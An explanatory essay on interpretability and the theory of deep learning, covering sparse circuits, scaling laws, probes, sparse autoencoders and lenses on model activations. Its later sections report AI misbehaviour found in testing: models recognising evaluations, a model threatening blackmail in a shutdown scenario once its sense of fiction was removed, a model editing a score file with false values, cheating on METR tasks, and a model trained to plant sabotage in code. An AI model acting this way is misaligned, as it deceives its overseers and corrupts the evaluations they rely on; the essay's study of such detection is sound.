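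The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. Even the bracket circuit was less tidy than the sketch. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and some less important parts have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced it without knowing the task in advance.

Evidence from 2026 on whether sparsity makes networks simpler is mixed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the surviving weights have individually stateable meanings, far more than in dense models. Single weights are the most detailed level at which anyone could hope to interpret a network. But Jacob Drori, who replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues, presents evidence in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*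 that the circuits do not match the model's real computations. If he is right, the search for the smallest circuit may find something simpler than what the model does, and part of the 16-fold difference could come from the search.

How a network becomes sparse may matter too. In *Sparse but not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) deleted weights from vision transformers after training. The circuits had about 2.5 times fewer connections, but the networks were not consistently easier to interpret. Deleting weights from a finished network leaves it with the features it had already learned, whereas a network that is sparse during training has to learn features that work with few connections. Zhang's result therefore does not refute the OpenAI study, but it shows that counting connections is a poor substitute for checking whether people can understand the network.

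To study existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second example worked less well, and the researchers call both preliminary. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) pursues the same goal by rewriting a dense model's weights in a sparse form.

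In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Leo Gao argues that researchers should still aim to understand networks fully, although some other groups had turned to less ambitious goals. He thinks this programme is still viable because circuits keep getting simpler while the tests of their faithfulness get stricter. He also argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out why a model misbehaves, much as it does for a programmer who is debugging. This second argument gives a reason to want full understanding but doesn't show whether it is possible.

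He and his colleagues are more guarded in their paper, where they write that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". To find out, they would like to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and see whether the same small patterns of connections recur. If they do, a catalogue of patterns could replace a description of millions of separate connections. But the description will grow with the model if each new ability brings mostly new patterns.

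## Simple laws of learning that do not require reading the weights

The short description that optimists are looking for may be a law about training, which mapping a trained network would not reveal. Lillicrap and Kording proposed that we understand networks through their training recipe, which is compact, but you can't predict from the recipe alone how good the resulting network will be. Engineers forecast that with scaling laws, which require no knowledge of what any weight does. Some theorists expect a science of such laws to develop.

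### Forecasting the average error

A language model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average loss over a test text falls smoothly as models get larger, and a power law describes the fall well:

L(N) = E + A/N^α

N is the number of weights. E is the loss that would remain even in an infinitely large model, since nobody can predict every word of a text. A sets the size of the rest of the loss, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. Similar formulas relate the loss to the amount of training text and to computing power.

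Suppose that E = 1 and α = 0.08, and that a model with 10 million weights has a loss of 3:

| Weights | Removable part | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5% |
| 100 million | 1.66 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 1 billion | 1.38 | 2.38 | 9% |
| 10 billion | 1.15 | 2.15 | 12% |

These numbers are made up, but α is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020. A company that had trained the first three models could solve for the formula's three unknowns (E, A and α) and forecast the fourth model's loss before paying to train it. Progress under this formula is slow, since halving the removable part of the loss would take about 5,800 times as many weights.

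However, the loss is an average over tokens, so different changes can lower it by the same amount. If it falls by 0.1, the model may have improved slightly on every token, or its loss may have fallen by 5 on 2% of tokens, perhaps the ones that require arithmetic, and stayed the same on the rest. The formula is the same in both cases, so it doesn't predict which abilities a larger model will have. It also gives no information about how the network works.

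Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines α. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this, but takes the regularity as a strong sign that a simple explanation exists.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues published their argument for a theory they expect and call "learning mechanics". In physics, mechanics is the study of how forces move objects. Here the object is the network's full set of weights, and the gradient of the loss acts as the force. The theory would predict aggregate quantities for typical networks and leave out most of the detail. Simon and colleagues think the main obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, because the rule that updates the weights is known exactly and researchers can measure everything that happens during training.

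They offer five lines of evidence:

- Some simplified networks have learning equations that people can solve exactly.
- Networks often become easier to describe as their width or depth approaches infinity, much as the ideal gas law assumes an infinite number of molecules but works for real gases.
- Simple formulas describe some aggregate quantities in real networks, such as the loss.
- Theorists can separate the effects of training settings, such as the step size, from those of the network's size.
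- Networks with different designs and training data turn out alike in many ways.

One of the formulas concerns sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss around the current weights in the direction where it curves most. When training uses the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays near that value. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η. With η = 0.1, this limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, the factor is −0.9, and the weights overshoot the bottom by less each time. At 21, the factor is −1.1, and the overshoots grow until they push the weights towards a flatter region. Researchers can therefore predict the approximate sharpness of the trained network from the step size alone.

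The work on training settings already lets engineers tune the step size on a narrow network and reuse it on a much wider one, provided they scale the weights and updates with width according to the theory. But this theory describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say it doesn't fully explain how well the method works at realistic widths.

The evidence that networks turn out alike is mixed. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Whether networks also learn the same internal representations depends on how researchers measure similarity.

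### A network simple enough to solve

The main solvable example is the deep linear network, which leaves out the step that turns negative values into zero. Its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, but the weights in successive layers multiply each other, so its training is still nonlinear.

The smallest version has one input x and two weights, and outputs w₂w₁x. Suppose the right answer is always s times x. Write u for the product w₁w₂, so that training should bring u to s. If the two weights start out equal and the steps are very small, gradient descent gives:

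du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the equation for a population that grows until it reaches a limit. Small weights make u small, which makes learning slow at first. Then u rises quickly and levels off at s. If it starts at u₀, it gets halfway at time:

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s)

With u₀ = 0.001, a network gets halfway to learning a strong relationship (s = 3) at t = 1.33 and a weaker one (s = 1) at t = 3.45. With one weight instead of two, the equation would be du/dt = s − u, and starting from zero the network would get halfway at t = 0.69 for both. The second layer therefore makes the network learn the stronger relationship first.

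In 2014 Saxe and colleagues showed that training a larger deep linear network can reduce to independent copies of this equation, one for each pattern in how the outputs vary with the inputs. This requires specially chosen starting weights and uncorrelated inputs. The network then learns the patterns one at a time, starting with the strongest. A theorist can predict the order from the data and the size of the starting weights, without looking at the trained network. Nonlinear networks often follow a similar order, learning simple functions before complicated ones.

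### Physics, biology and the frontier

Simon and colleagues don't expect learning mechanics to replace mechanistic interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. An equation for how weights change during training is too low-level to show that a neuron responds to Colorado.

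They do think each field can help the other. A theory of training could show when the usual assumptions of interpretability research hold, such as the assumption that only a few features matter on any one input. It could also explain why particular mechanisms form, as evolution explains why animals have particular organs. Interpretability researchers, in turn, find mechanisms for theorists to explain. Theorists have already modelled how induction heads arise and why networks that do addition use sines and cosines.

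This division of labour is sensible, but the solvable models are far simpler than frontier systems. A deep linear network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has, so it cannot compute XOR. The other main solvable model keeps the nonlinear step but assumes that the weights barely change during training. Its internal features then barely change either, so it leaves out feature learning, which is what most needs explaining. Simon and colleagues list finding a general model that avoids both limitations as an open problem.

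They answer that a theory can be useful before it explains a whole language model, and the transfer of step sizes from small networks to large ones is a good example. This answer defends the research as useful but does little to support the paper's title. They also address the objection that people have sought such a theory for decades without success. They reply that large networks now give theorists far more to measure, more researchers are working on the problem, and major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. These are reasons to keep trying, but they would also apply to a programme that was going to fail.

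Another objection is that the field needs a theory of data. Simon and colleagues agree, and think it needs a theory of learning too. They consider predicting scaling exponents in advance a decisive test for any theory of scaling.

### Predicting an exponent from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use two measurements of text to try to derive the law that relates loss to the amount of training text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, which is roughly as 1/n^β. The second is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls towards a floor as the number n of known preceding tokens grows, with the excess above the floor shrinking roughly as 1/n^γ.

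In a training text of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P. A model can only learn correlations that stand out from this noise, which limits how far back it can usefully look. The limit n* is where the two are equal:

1/n*^β = 1/√P, so n* = P^(1/(2β))

The excess uncertainty at that distance is 1/n*^γ, so the removable part of the loss should shrink as:

1/P^(γ/(2β))

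For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text would let a model use context from 3.7 times as far back and would cut the removable loss by about 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the loss curves of models the researchers trained.

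The result is impressive because the researchers did not adjust the exponent to fit those curves. But they could not measure γ by counting, since long strings of tokens rarely repeat. They estimated it from the losses of trained networks instead, so the measurement isn't fully independent of training, though several kinds of network gave similar values, which supports treating γ as a property of the text. The usable context in their experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while frontier models can take in more than 100,000 at once and train on trillions.

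The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and n-gram models. So even a law based on text statistics depends on the kind of network, though using it doesn't require reading the weights.

### Many sudden steps that add up to a smooth curve

A scaling law could also follow from mechanisms inside the network. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. They call these skills quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and models acquire the most frequently used skills first. The share of tokens that need the kth skill falls with its rank:

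pₖ ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

A model with the first n skills still has a higher loss on every token that needs one of the others. When n is large, these tokens make up a share of roughly:

pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + … ∝ 1/n^α

If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N, and the removable part of the loss is proportional to 1/N^α, as in the scaling law. With α = 1, for example, the share of tokens that need a missing skill is 5.8% after ten skills, 0.6% after 100 and 0.06% after 1,000. The model acquires each skill in a single step, but the later steps are too small to see in the average.

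Michaud and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 500 tasks, some much more common than others. For each task, a small network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 contained an odd number of ones. On any one task, the network's loss stayed high and then dropped abruptly, much like the sudden generalisation in modular addition. Averaged over all the tasks, the loss followed a smooth power law.

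The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for six Pythia models, leaving out the largest because it did not fit the curve. To look for skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those whose losses depended on the weights in similar ways. Many groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. If the theory is right, a plot of group size against rank on logarithmic scales should have a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so any slope between about −0.9 and −1.3 would have agreed with the theory.

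The loss on most tokens also fell at several model sizes instead of dropping at one. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if most tokens need several skills, but they admit that a smooth process might explain it more simply. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" says that if its model is right, understanding a network comes down to listing its skills. The paper's exponent, α = 0.083, implies that the list would be very long, because halving the removable loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills. This is an extreme case of the heavy tail that Lillicrap and Kording expected, in which there are always more useful rules to find.

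Later work supports parts of the model and changes others. Cagnetta and colleagues cite proofs that the mechanism works in several simplified settings. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites Kangaslahti and colleagues, who divided a language model's loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average hides. It also cites evidence that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, so frequency alone can't determine the order of learning.

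*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for the number of weights well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of training steps. This model seems closer to published results, though the paper does not claim that it fully describes scaling.

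*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the original model to cases where training text is scarce. Repeating the same text doesn't supply examples of new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger network depends on the amount of unique text. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* combines the skills explanation with a rival one, in which a network approximates a smooth function over data that vary in relatively few ways.

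Other results show that a power law doesn't require quanta. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, Barkeshli and colleagues found power-law scaling on data with no explicit power law in them, and Liu and colleagues found that superposition can produce it too. Several mechanisms can therefore produce a smooth curve, so the curve alone isn't enough to identify which one is at work.

### Why photographs are learnable

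Batterman and Woodward argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* that people can learn a good deal about why vision networks succeed without a detailed account of their inner workings. Photographs are far more orderly than classical learning theory requires. The theory allows for any data, including data that a network with more weights than training examples would memorise and then fail on new examples.

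Their main example comes from the 1990s, when Ruderman and Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. They averaged the pictures over larger and larger blocks of pixels, up to 32 by 32. After they adjusted for overall contrast, light and dark values had the same distribution at every block size. The strength of the detail at spatial frequency k (how many times light and dark alternate over a given distance) also followed a power law:

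S(k) = A/k^(2−η)

Here η is a small correction, unrelated to the step size in training. It was 0.19 for these photographs, and converting them all to pure black and white changed it only to 0.20.

Ruderman explained the pattern by imagining pieces of cardboard in random shapes and shades, dropped one on top of another. Two pixels on the same piece have the same brightness, and two on different pieces have unrelated brightnesses. If the apparent sizes of the pieces follow a power law, so does the correlation between pixels.

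Correlations between pairs of pixels are not enough to tell categories apart. In work with Stephan Wojtowytsch, Batterman and Woodward found that these correlations did little to separate handwritten sevens from fours, while correlations among three pixels began to distinguish them. They also cite experiments by Refinetti and colleagues that suggest networks learn averages and pairwise correlations first and more complicated correlations later.

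This helps explain why networks can generalise from photographs, but it is less informative about what a trained network does. Any classifier that can't rely on correlations between pairs has to use more complicated ones, so the claim that networks find them is almost certainly true but not very informative unless it specifies which ones. The data also don't determine which mechanism a network learns, as the Clock and Pizza networks showed for addition.

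Batterman and Woodward also give an example from materials science that shows how averages can mislead. A block is made of alternating layers, half conductor and half insulator. If the insulator has a thermal conductivity of 1 and the conductor 10, the block's conductivity is 5.5 for heat travelling along the layers but only 1.8 for heat travelling across them. The materials and their amounts are the same in both cases, so one has to know their arrangement to predict the conductivity. Batterman and Woodward conclude that scientists should study structure at scales between the smallest parts and the whole.

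### What happened to the gas laws

Simon and colleagues point out that engineers built steam engines before anyone had a theory of heat, and the engines helped motivate thermodynamics. Michaud and colleagues hope that skills could serve as a kind of statistical physics for neural networks, connecting the training of individual weights with a network's overall performance. The history of physics is therefore a natural test of whether a deeper theory replaces the laws it explains.

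The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Scientists found it through measurement, and physicists later derived it from molecules bouncing off the walls of a container. The derivation explained why the law holds and when it fails, for example when the molecules are packed so closely that their own size matters. Molecular theory replaced the law as the explanation, but engineers still use the law because tracking every molecule in a tyre would be impractical and would add nothing useful to what they know about its pressure.

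A well-confirmed account of skills would probably do the same for scaling laws. It would explain the exponent and help engineers tell when the curve was about to bend, perhaps because they were running out of unique text. They would still make their forecasts by fitting the curve to small models and extrapolating.

The comparison with gases gives less support to mapping a particular network. A full set of circuits for one language model would be more like a record of the molecules in one tyre, and physicists derived the gas law without following any individual molecule. Similarly, Michaud and colleagues' derivation uses how often each skill is needed and how many weights it takes up, but not what the skill is.

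There are also good reasons to want that record for a network, though nobody wants it for a tyre. Lillicrap and Kording noted that neurons, unlike gas molecules, may not be interchangeable. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so random fluctuations in their number are smaller than one part in a hundred billion and engineers can safely ignore them. In a network, rare errors can matter even when they barely change the average loss. If a model goes badly wrong on one token in a million and its loss there rises by 10, the average loss rises by 0.00001, which nobody would notice on a scaling curve. A model that produces a billion tokens a day would make that error about a thousand times a day.

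A gas also has no purpose, so its pressure can't be a mistake, whereas people use a network to do a job, and it can make mistakes. The average loss gives a wrong comma the same weight as a wrong drug dose if the model assigned the right token the same probability in both cases. The gas law gives an engine designer the pressure on the piston, which the designer needs to know. A hospital needs to know whether a model will get doses right, and no known law predicts this from the average loss. Simon and colleagues accept that a model's behaviour needs study at its own level.

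## What looking inside adds to testing from outside

A hospital can test whether a model gets drug doses right by giving it several thousand dosing questions and counting the mistakes, so it doesn't have to infer this from the model's average loss. To be worth using alongside that test, let alone instead of it, a description of the model's insides has to provide information the test can't, or provide the same information with fewer resources. Since 2025, researchers have compared internal tools with simpler methods on the same tasks. Most of these comparisons involved sparse autoencoders, and the simpler methods usually did better.

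### Catching harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Nanda, published a comparison that helped persuade them to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. The task was to detect harmful requests sent to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model. Users can disguise such requests with jailbreaks, text that tricks a model into complying. Harmless requests can also look harmful, such as when someone pastes in a violent instruction and only asks how many words it contains.

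The simplest tool was a linear probe, which scores a prompt by a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. The researchers trained it on labelled prompts so that a high score means the request is probably harmful. The alternative was a probe that could use only a few items from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The researchers expected this one to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because an ordinary probe uses thousands of activations and can pick up incidental patterns in the training prompts, such as their punctuation. Using only a few meaningful items should make that less likely.

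They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A single dictionary item couldn't separate the training prompts. About 20 items together could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had expected them to do better. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

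The trouble arises partly because the autoencoder loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. So a reconstruction can look nearly perfect on familiar data and still lack information that a tool needs on unfamiliar data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a more direct test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance.

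The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the items that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmless collection contained questions and the harmful one contained only instructions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before they ran the comparison, which made the ordinary probe more reliable too. But this use tells people about a dataset rather than about the network, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods found accidental correlations and poor-quality data about as well. It also reports that adding autoencoders to a combination of other classifiers gave no consistent improvement. The same researchers admit in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results had misled them several times, and that the gains disappeared whenever they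 looked hard for a strong alternative.

Even with the ordinary probe's near-perfect score, most of its alarms could be false if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that one request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, it flags 990 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of its alarms are false. Because the probe takes little compute, it would still be useful as a first check to select requests for a closer look.

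### Why a probe can work without a mechanism

A probe can detect harmful requests if some combination of a model's activations tends to be higher for them. Suppose a model represents whether a request mentions weapons, whether it asks for secrecy and whether it asks for step-by-step instructions, but never combines the three. A probe can add them up and flag requests with a high total. It then detects harmful intent well, although no part of the model represents harmful intent.

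Smith and colleagues suggest that the dictionary items may have done badly because the model has no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no item for it. They also consider faults in the dictionary itself, such as a lack of important features or a tendency to represent accidental correlations as cleanly as real ones, and they suspect a mixture of causes.

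Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, concluded in a discussion of their post that even a perfect dictionary might not have beaten the ordinary probe, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether autoencoders find real features. He also would not count a probe as interpretability when people use it only to classify. This seems right, because such a probe is a statistical description that takes activations as its input. It doesn't show how the model gets from prompt to answer, step by step, and people can use it without understanding its weights.

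Nanda replied that he had changed his mind based on much more than this one experiment. He said that several other attempts at practical tasks had failed, sparse autoencoders had many technical flaws, and the few successes seemed contrived or consisted of finding new hypotheses. He argued that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, good uses for them should be easier to find.

### Making a model talk about something

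Changing a model's output is a better test of mechanism than classifying prompts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities on two Gemma models, using 500 concepts taken from published labels of dictionary items.

For detection, each method had to recognise passages that contained the concept. For steering, each had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction. Another language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: did it include the concept (c), did it follow the instruction (i), and was it fluent (f)? The overall score was the harmonic mean:

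score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. This scoring penalizes methods that insert the concept so strongly that the answer stops making sense.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting: ask a language model to detect or include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: train a small set of extra weights on examples | – | 0.615 |
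| ReFT-r1: train one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, item chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, item chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Classifier that only counts words | 0.914 | – |

Prompting was by far the best method for steering, and it requires no access to the model's insides. Subtracting one average activation from another, a fairly crude method, beat the autoencoder at both tasks. For detection, the word counter came within 0.003 of the better autoencoder method. Wu and colleagues note that the word counter relies on regularities in the passages, which a language model wrote, so it might do worse on natural text. Even so, the detection task seems to have required very little looking inside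 the model.

The linear probe is the most instructive row. It was nearly the best detector and one of the worst ways to steer. A made-up example with two activations shows how that can happen:

x₁ = concept + formality
x₂ = formality

To detect the concept, a probe should compute x₁ − x₂, which cancels the formality, so its weights are 1 and −1. Suppose a researcher uses these weights to steer the model, adding 1 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. In later layers that read the two activations in the same way, the concept will be 2 higher and the formality 1 lower. To raise the concept by 1 without changing the formality, the researcher should have added 1 to x₁ and left x₂ alone. The probe's weights are correct for detecting the concept but wrong for steering, and the researcher could not learn this from good detection scores.

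*AxBench* acknowledges a weakness. A program labelled the dictionary items, and it often described single words when the item stood for something broader. If the label is wrong, steering with the item will fail even if the item is meaningful.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to correct the labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each dictionary item's activity predicted each tag, filtered out items that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each item. On several forums, the autoencoder now steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in 2025, but it still did worse than prompting.

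When the researchers stopped filtering items by likely effect and chose them by correlation with the tags alone, steering got only slightly worse. So an item that reliably accompanies a topic in text usually does push the model towards that topic, though the linear probe showed that this isn't guaranteed.

But the comparison favours the autoencoder. Its items were fifty matches from each of eleven forums, at most 550 out of a dictionary of about 131,000. They also represent popular topics that are easy to work into an answer. Prompting did better on these topics too, while the LoRA scores came from the original, harder list. The study therefore shows that well-chosen items can steer the model, but not that a typical item does. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking what an item means than for running a product.

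### Searching for a hidden objective

Probes are well suited to detecting a known concept, because someone can collect labelled examples of it. Interpretability researchers have expected their methods to have an advantage in a different task, finding problems that nobody has described yet. Anthropic set such a task in its 2025 auditing experiment, in which several teams with different access to a model searched it for an objective that its trainers had deliberately hidden.

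Marks, who worked on the experiment, later qualified its evidence for sparse autoencoders. They had at first looked like the best available technique for part of the task, but semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning, also did well. He took this mainly as a sign that people can learn more from training data, without interpretability, than researchers had realised.

A team that gets both the weights and the training data may owe its success to the data, so a fair comparison gives both teams the data and only one of them the weights. An outside auditor may have no training data to search and have to choose between questioning the model and looking inside it. The case for internal tools is stronger for that auditor than for the company that trained the model.

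### When the test itself misleads

Testing from outside also has weaknesses, and two cases show that they aren't just a matter of running too few tests.

A behavioural test is informative only if the model would act the same way when nobody is testing it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

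How much this distorts the results depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it takes a situation to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests at random, testers will measure a rate of about 4%, which is a tolerable error. But if the tests it recognises are exactly the ones that would otherwise lead it to misbehave, testers may see no misbehaviour. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes behaviour-based safety measures in general as weak against a model that deceives the people checking it.

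The other case is a measurement of ability. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. All three estimates were based on the same behaviour.

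Looking inside the model would probably settle only part of the matter. Internal evidence might show whether the model had represented its shortcut as cheating, but METR would still have to decide whether a time horizon ought to measure what a model can achieve by any means or what an honest worker could rely on it for. METR could also block the shortcuts and run the tasks again without looking inside. If a model recognises that it is being tested, however, testers can build a more convincing test, but they can't easily find out from behaviour alone whether they have succeeded.

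### Reading what a model could say

In July 2026, Anthropic reported a way to look for cases where a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which turns a model's activations at a given layer into a ranked list of the words they make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

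To build the lens, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations at one layer changes the activations at the last layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens computes:

word scores = W · J · h

h stands for the activations at the chosen layer, J is their averaged effect on the last layer, and W contains the weights that turn the last layer into word scores. Unlike a probe, this method needs no labelled examples. The effect is averaged because in a single text it would mix what the activations generally dispose the model to say with what the model is doing in that particular text.

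One experiment gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered "8". It has to identify the animal first, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers even though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else unchanged. If the amounts were 3 and 0.2, for example, they would become 0.2 and 3. After the swap, the model answered "6".

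The researchers swapped the hidden intermediate step for a random alternative in 50 prompts like this one. The top answer changed as predicted 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. They also considered whether the pattern for "spider" already contains some "8". If it did, swapping the animals should work at the same depth as swapping the answers. But swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17%, which supports the idea that the animal comes first and the number second.

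This is more than a probe provides, since it identifies a step and confirms it by intervention. It is still much less than a circuit, because the lens doesn't show which weights produced "spider" or how later weights turn it into a number.

The lens also misses things, as one clear case in the paper shows. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage with lines of about equal width and break each line in roughly the right place, which requires some record of the line's length. No numbers appear in the lens while it does this, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties doesn't move the line breaks. When the researchers ask the model for the number of characters, the number appears in the lens, and the same swap changes the answer. So a word's absence from the lens does not show that the model lacks the information or isn't using it. The lens might also miss misbehaviour that is as routine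 for a model as breaking lines.

### Switching off the suspicion of a test

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes how the team applied the lens to a safety test. Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The test measures whether the model will blackmail him. Some earlier Claude models did, but Sonnet 4.5 never does.

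The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written a word. When the researchers removed the patterns for these and similar words and reran the test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its original perfect record accurately described its behaviour in the test but was poor evidence of how it would behave in a real office.

Of the evidence so far, this comes closest to showing something that outside testing would have missed, but the threats may have other explanations. Blackmail in a story harms nobody, so removing the concept of fiction takes away a legitimate reason for treating the scene differently, as well as the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Removing parts of a model can also disrupt it in ways that have little to do with what those parts represent, as happened with the neurons that seemed to store capitals. Before concluding that the model had concealed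 a propensity to make threats, one would want to know that removing equally prominent but unrelated words does not produce them too. Anthropic rightly says only that awareness of the test may have contributed to the good behaviour.

Companies have begun to use this kind of evidence in their checks before release. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. Anthropic reports that "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. Anyone could have detected the fraud by comparing the file before and after, so the lens adds only evidence that the model had represented the edit as manipulation, which makes an innocent mistake less likely.

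Anthropic used a simpler tool for a similar purpose with Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's 2026 system card (a company's report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic used a linear probe to estimate how often the model recognised a test, and the estimates ranged from 8% to 17%. Researchers can use such estimates to correct their interpretation of other tests without knowing how the model recognises a test, provided that the probe detects this recognition and not just features that tests tend to share.

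The lens revealed more than behaviour did in a model that researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the model's output looked unremarkable, but the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its answers. It showed nothing of the kind in an unmodified model. But the researchers knew what they had planted. Someone monitoring an unfamiliar model would not have that knowledge, and would also need to know how often such words appear when the model is doing something harmless, such as writing a detective story or checking code for fraud.

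### What would count as success

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the most demanding target in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, where he gave the company the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. By late 2026 nobody had shown this, although the lens made the target look less distant than the autoencoder results had. The published cases are individual catches, several of them in models with a planted fault, and they don't show how many problems a method misses. Measuring that requires a large set of known faults that the people searching have not seen.

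Nanda proposes a more modest goal that is easier to check. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers start from problems that matter for safety, try simple methods first and measure progress on concrete tasks. By this standard, understanding a network is a success when it helps with such a task more than the obvious alternatives do. Sparse autoencoders have mostly failed to meet that standard. Linear probes seem more likely to meet it, at least where a developer wants a monitor that uses little compute and runs alongside the model, although *AxBench* found them barely better at detection than a language model that reads the text.

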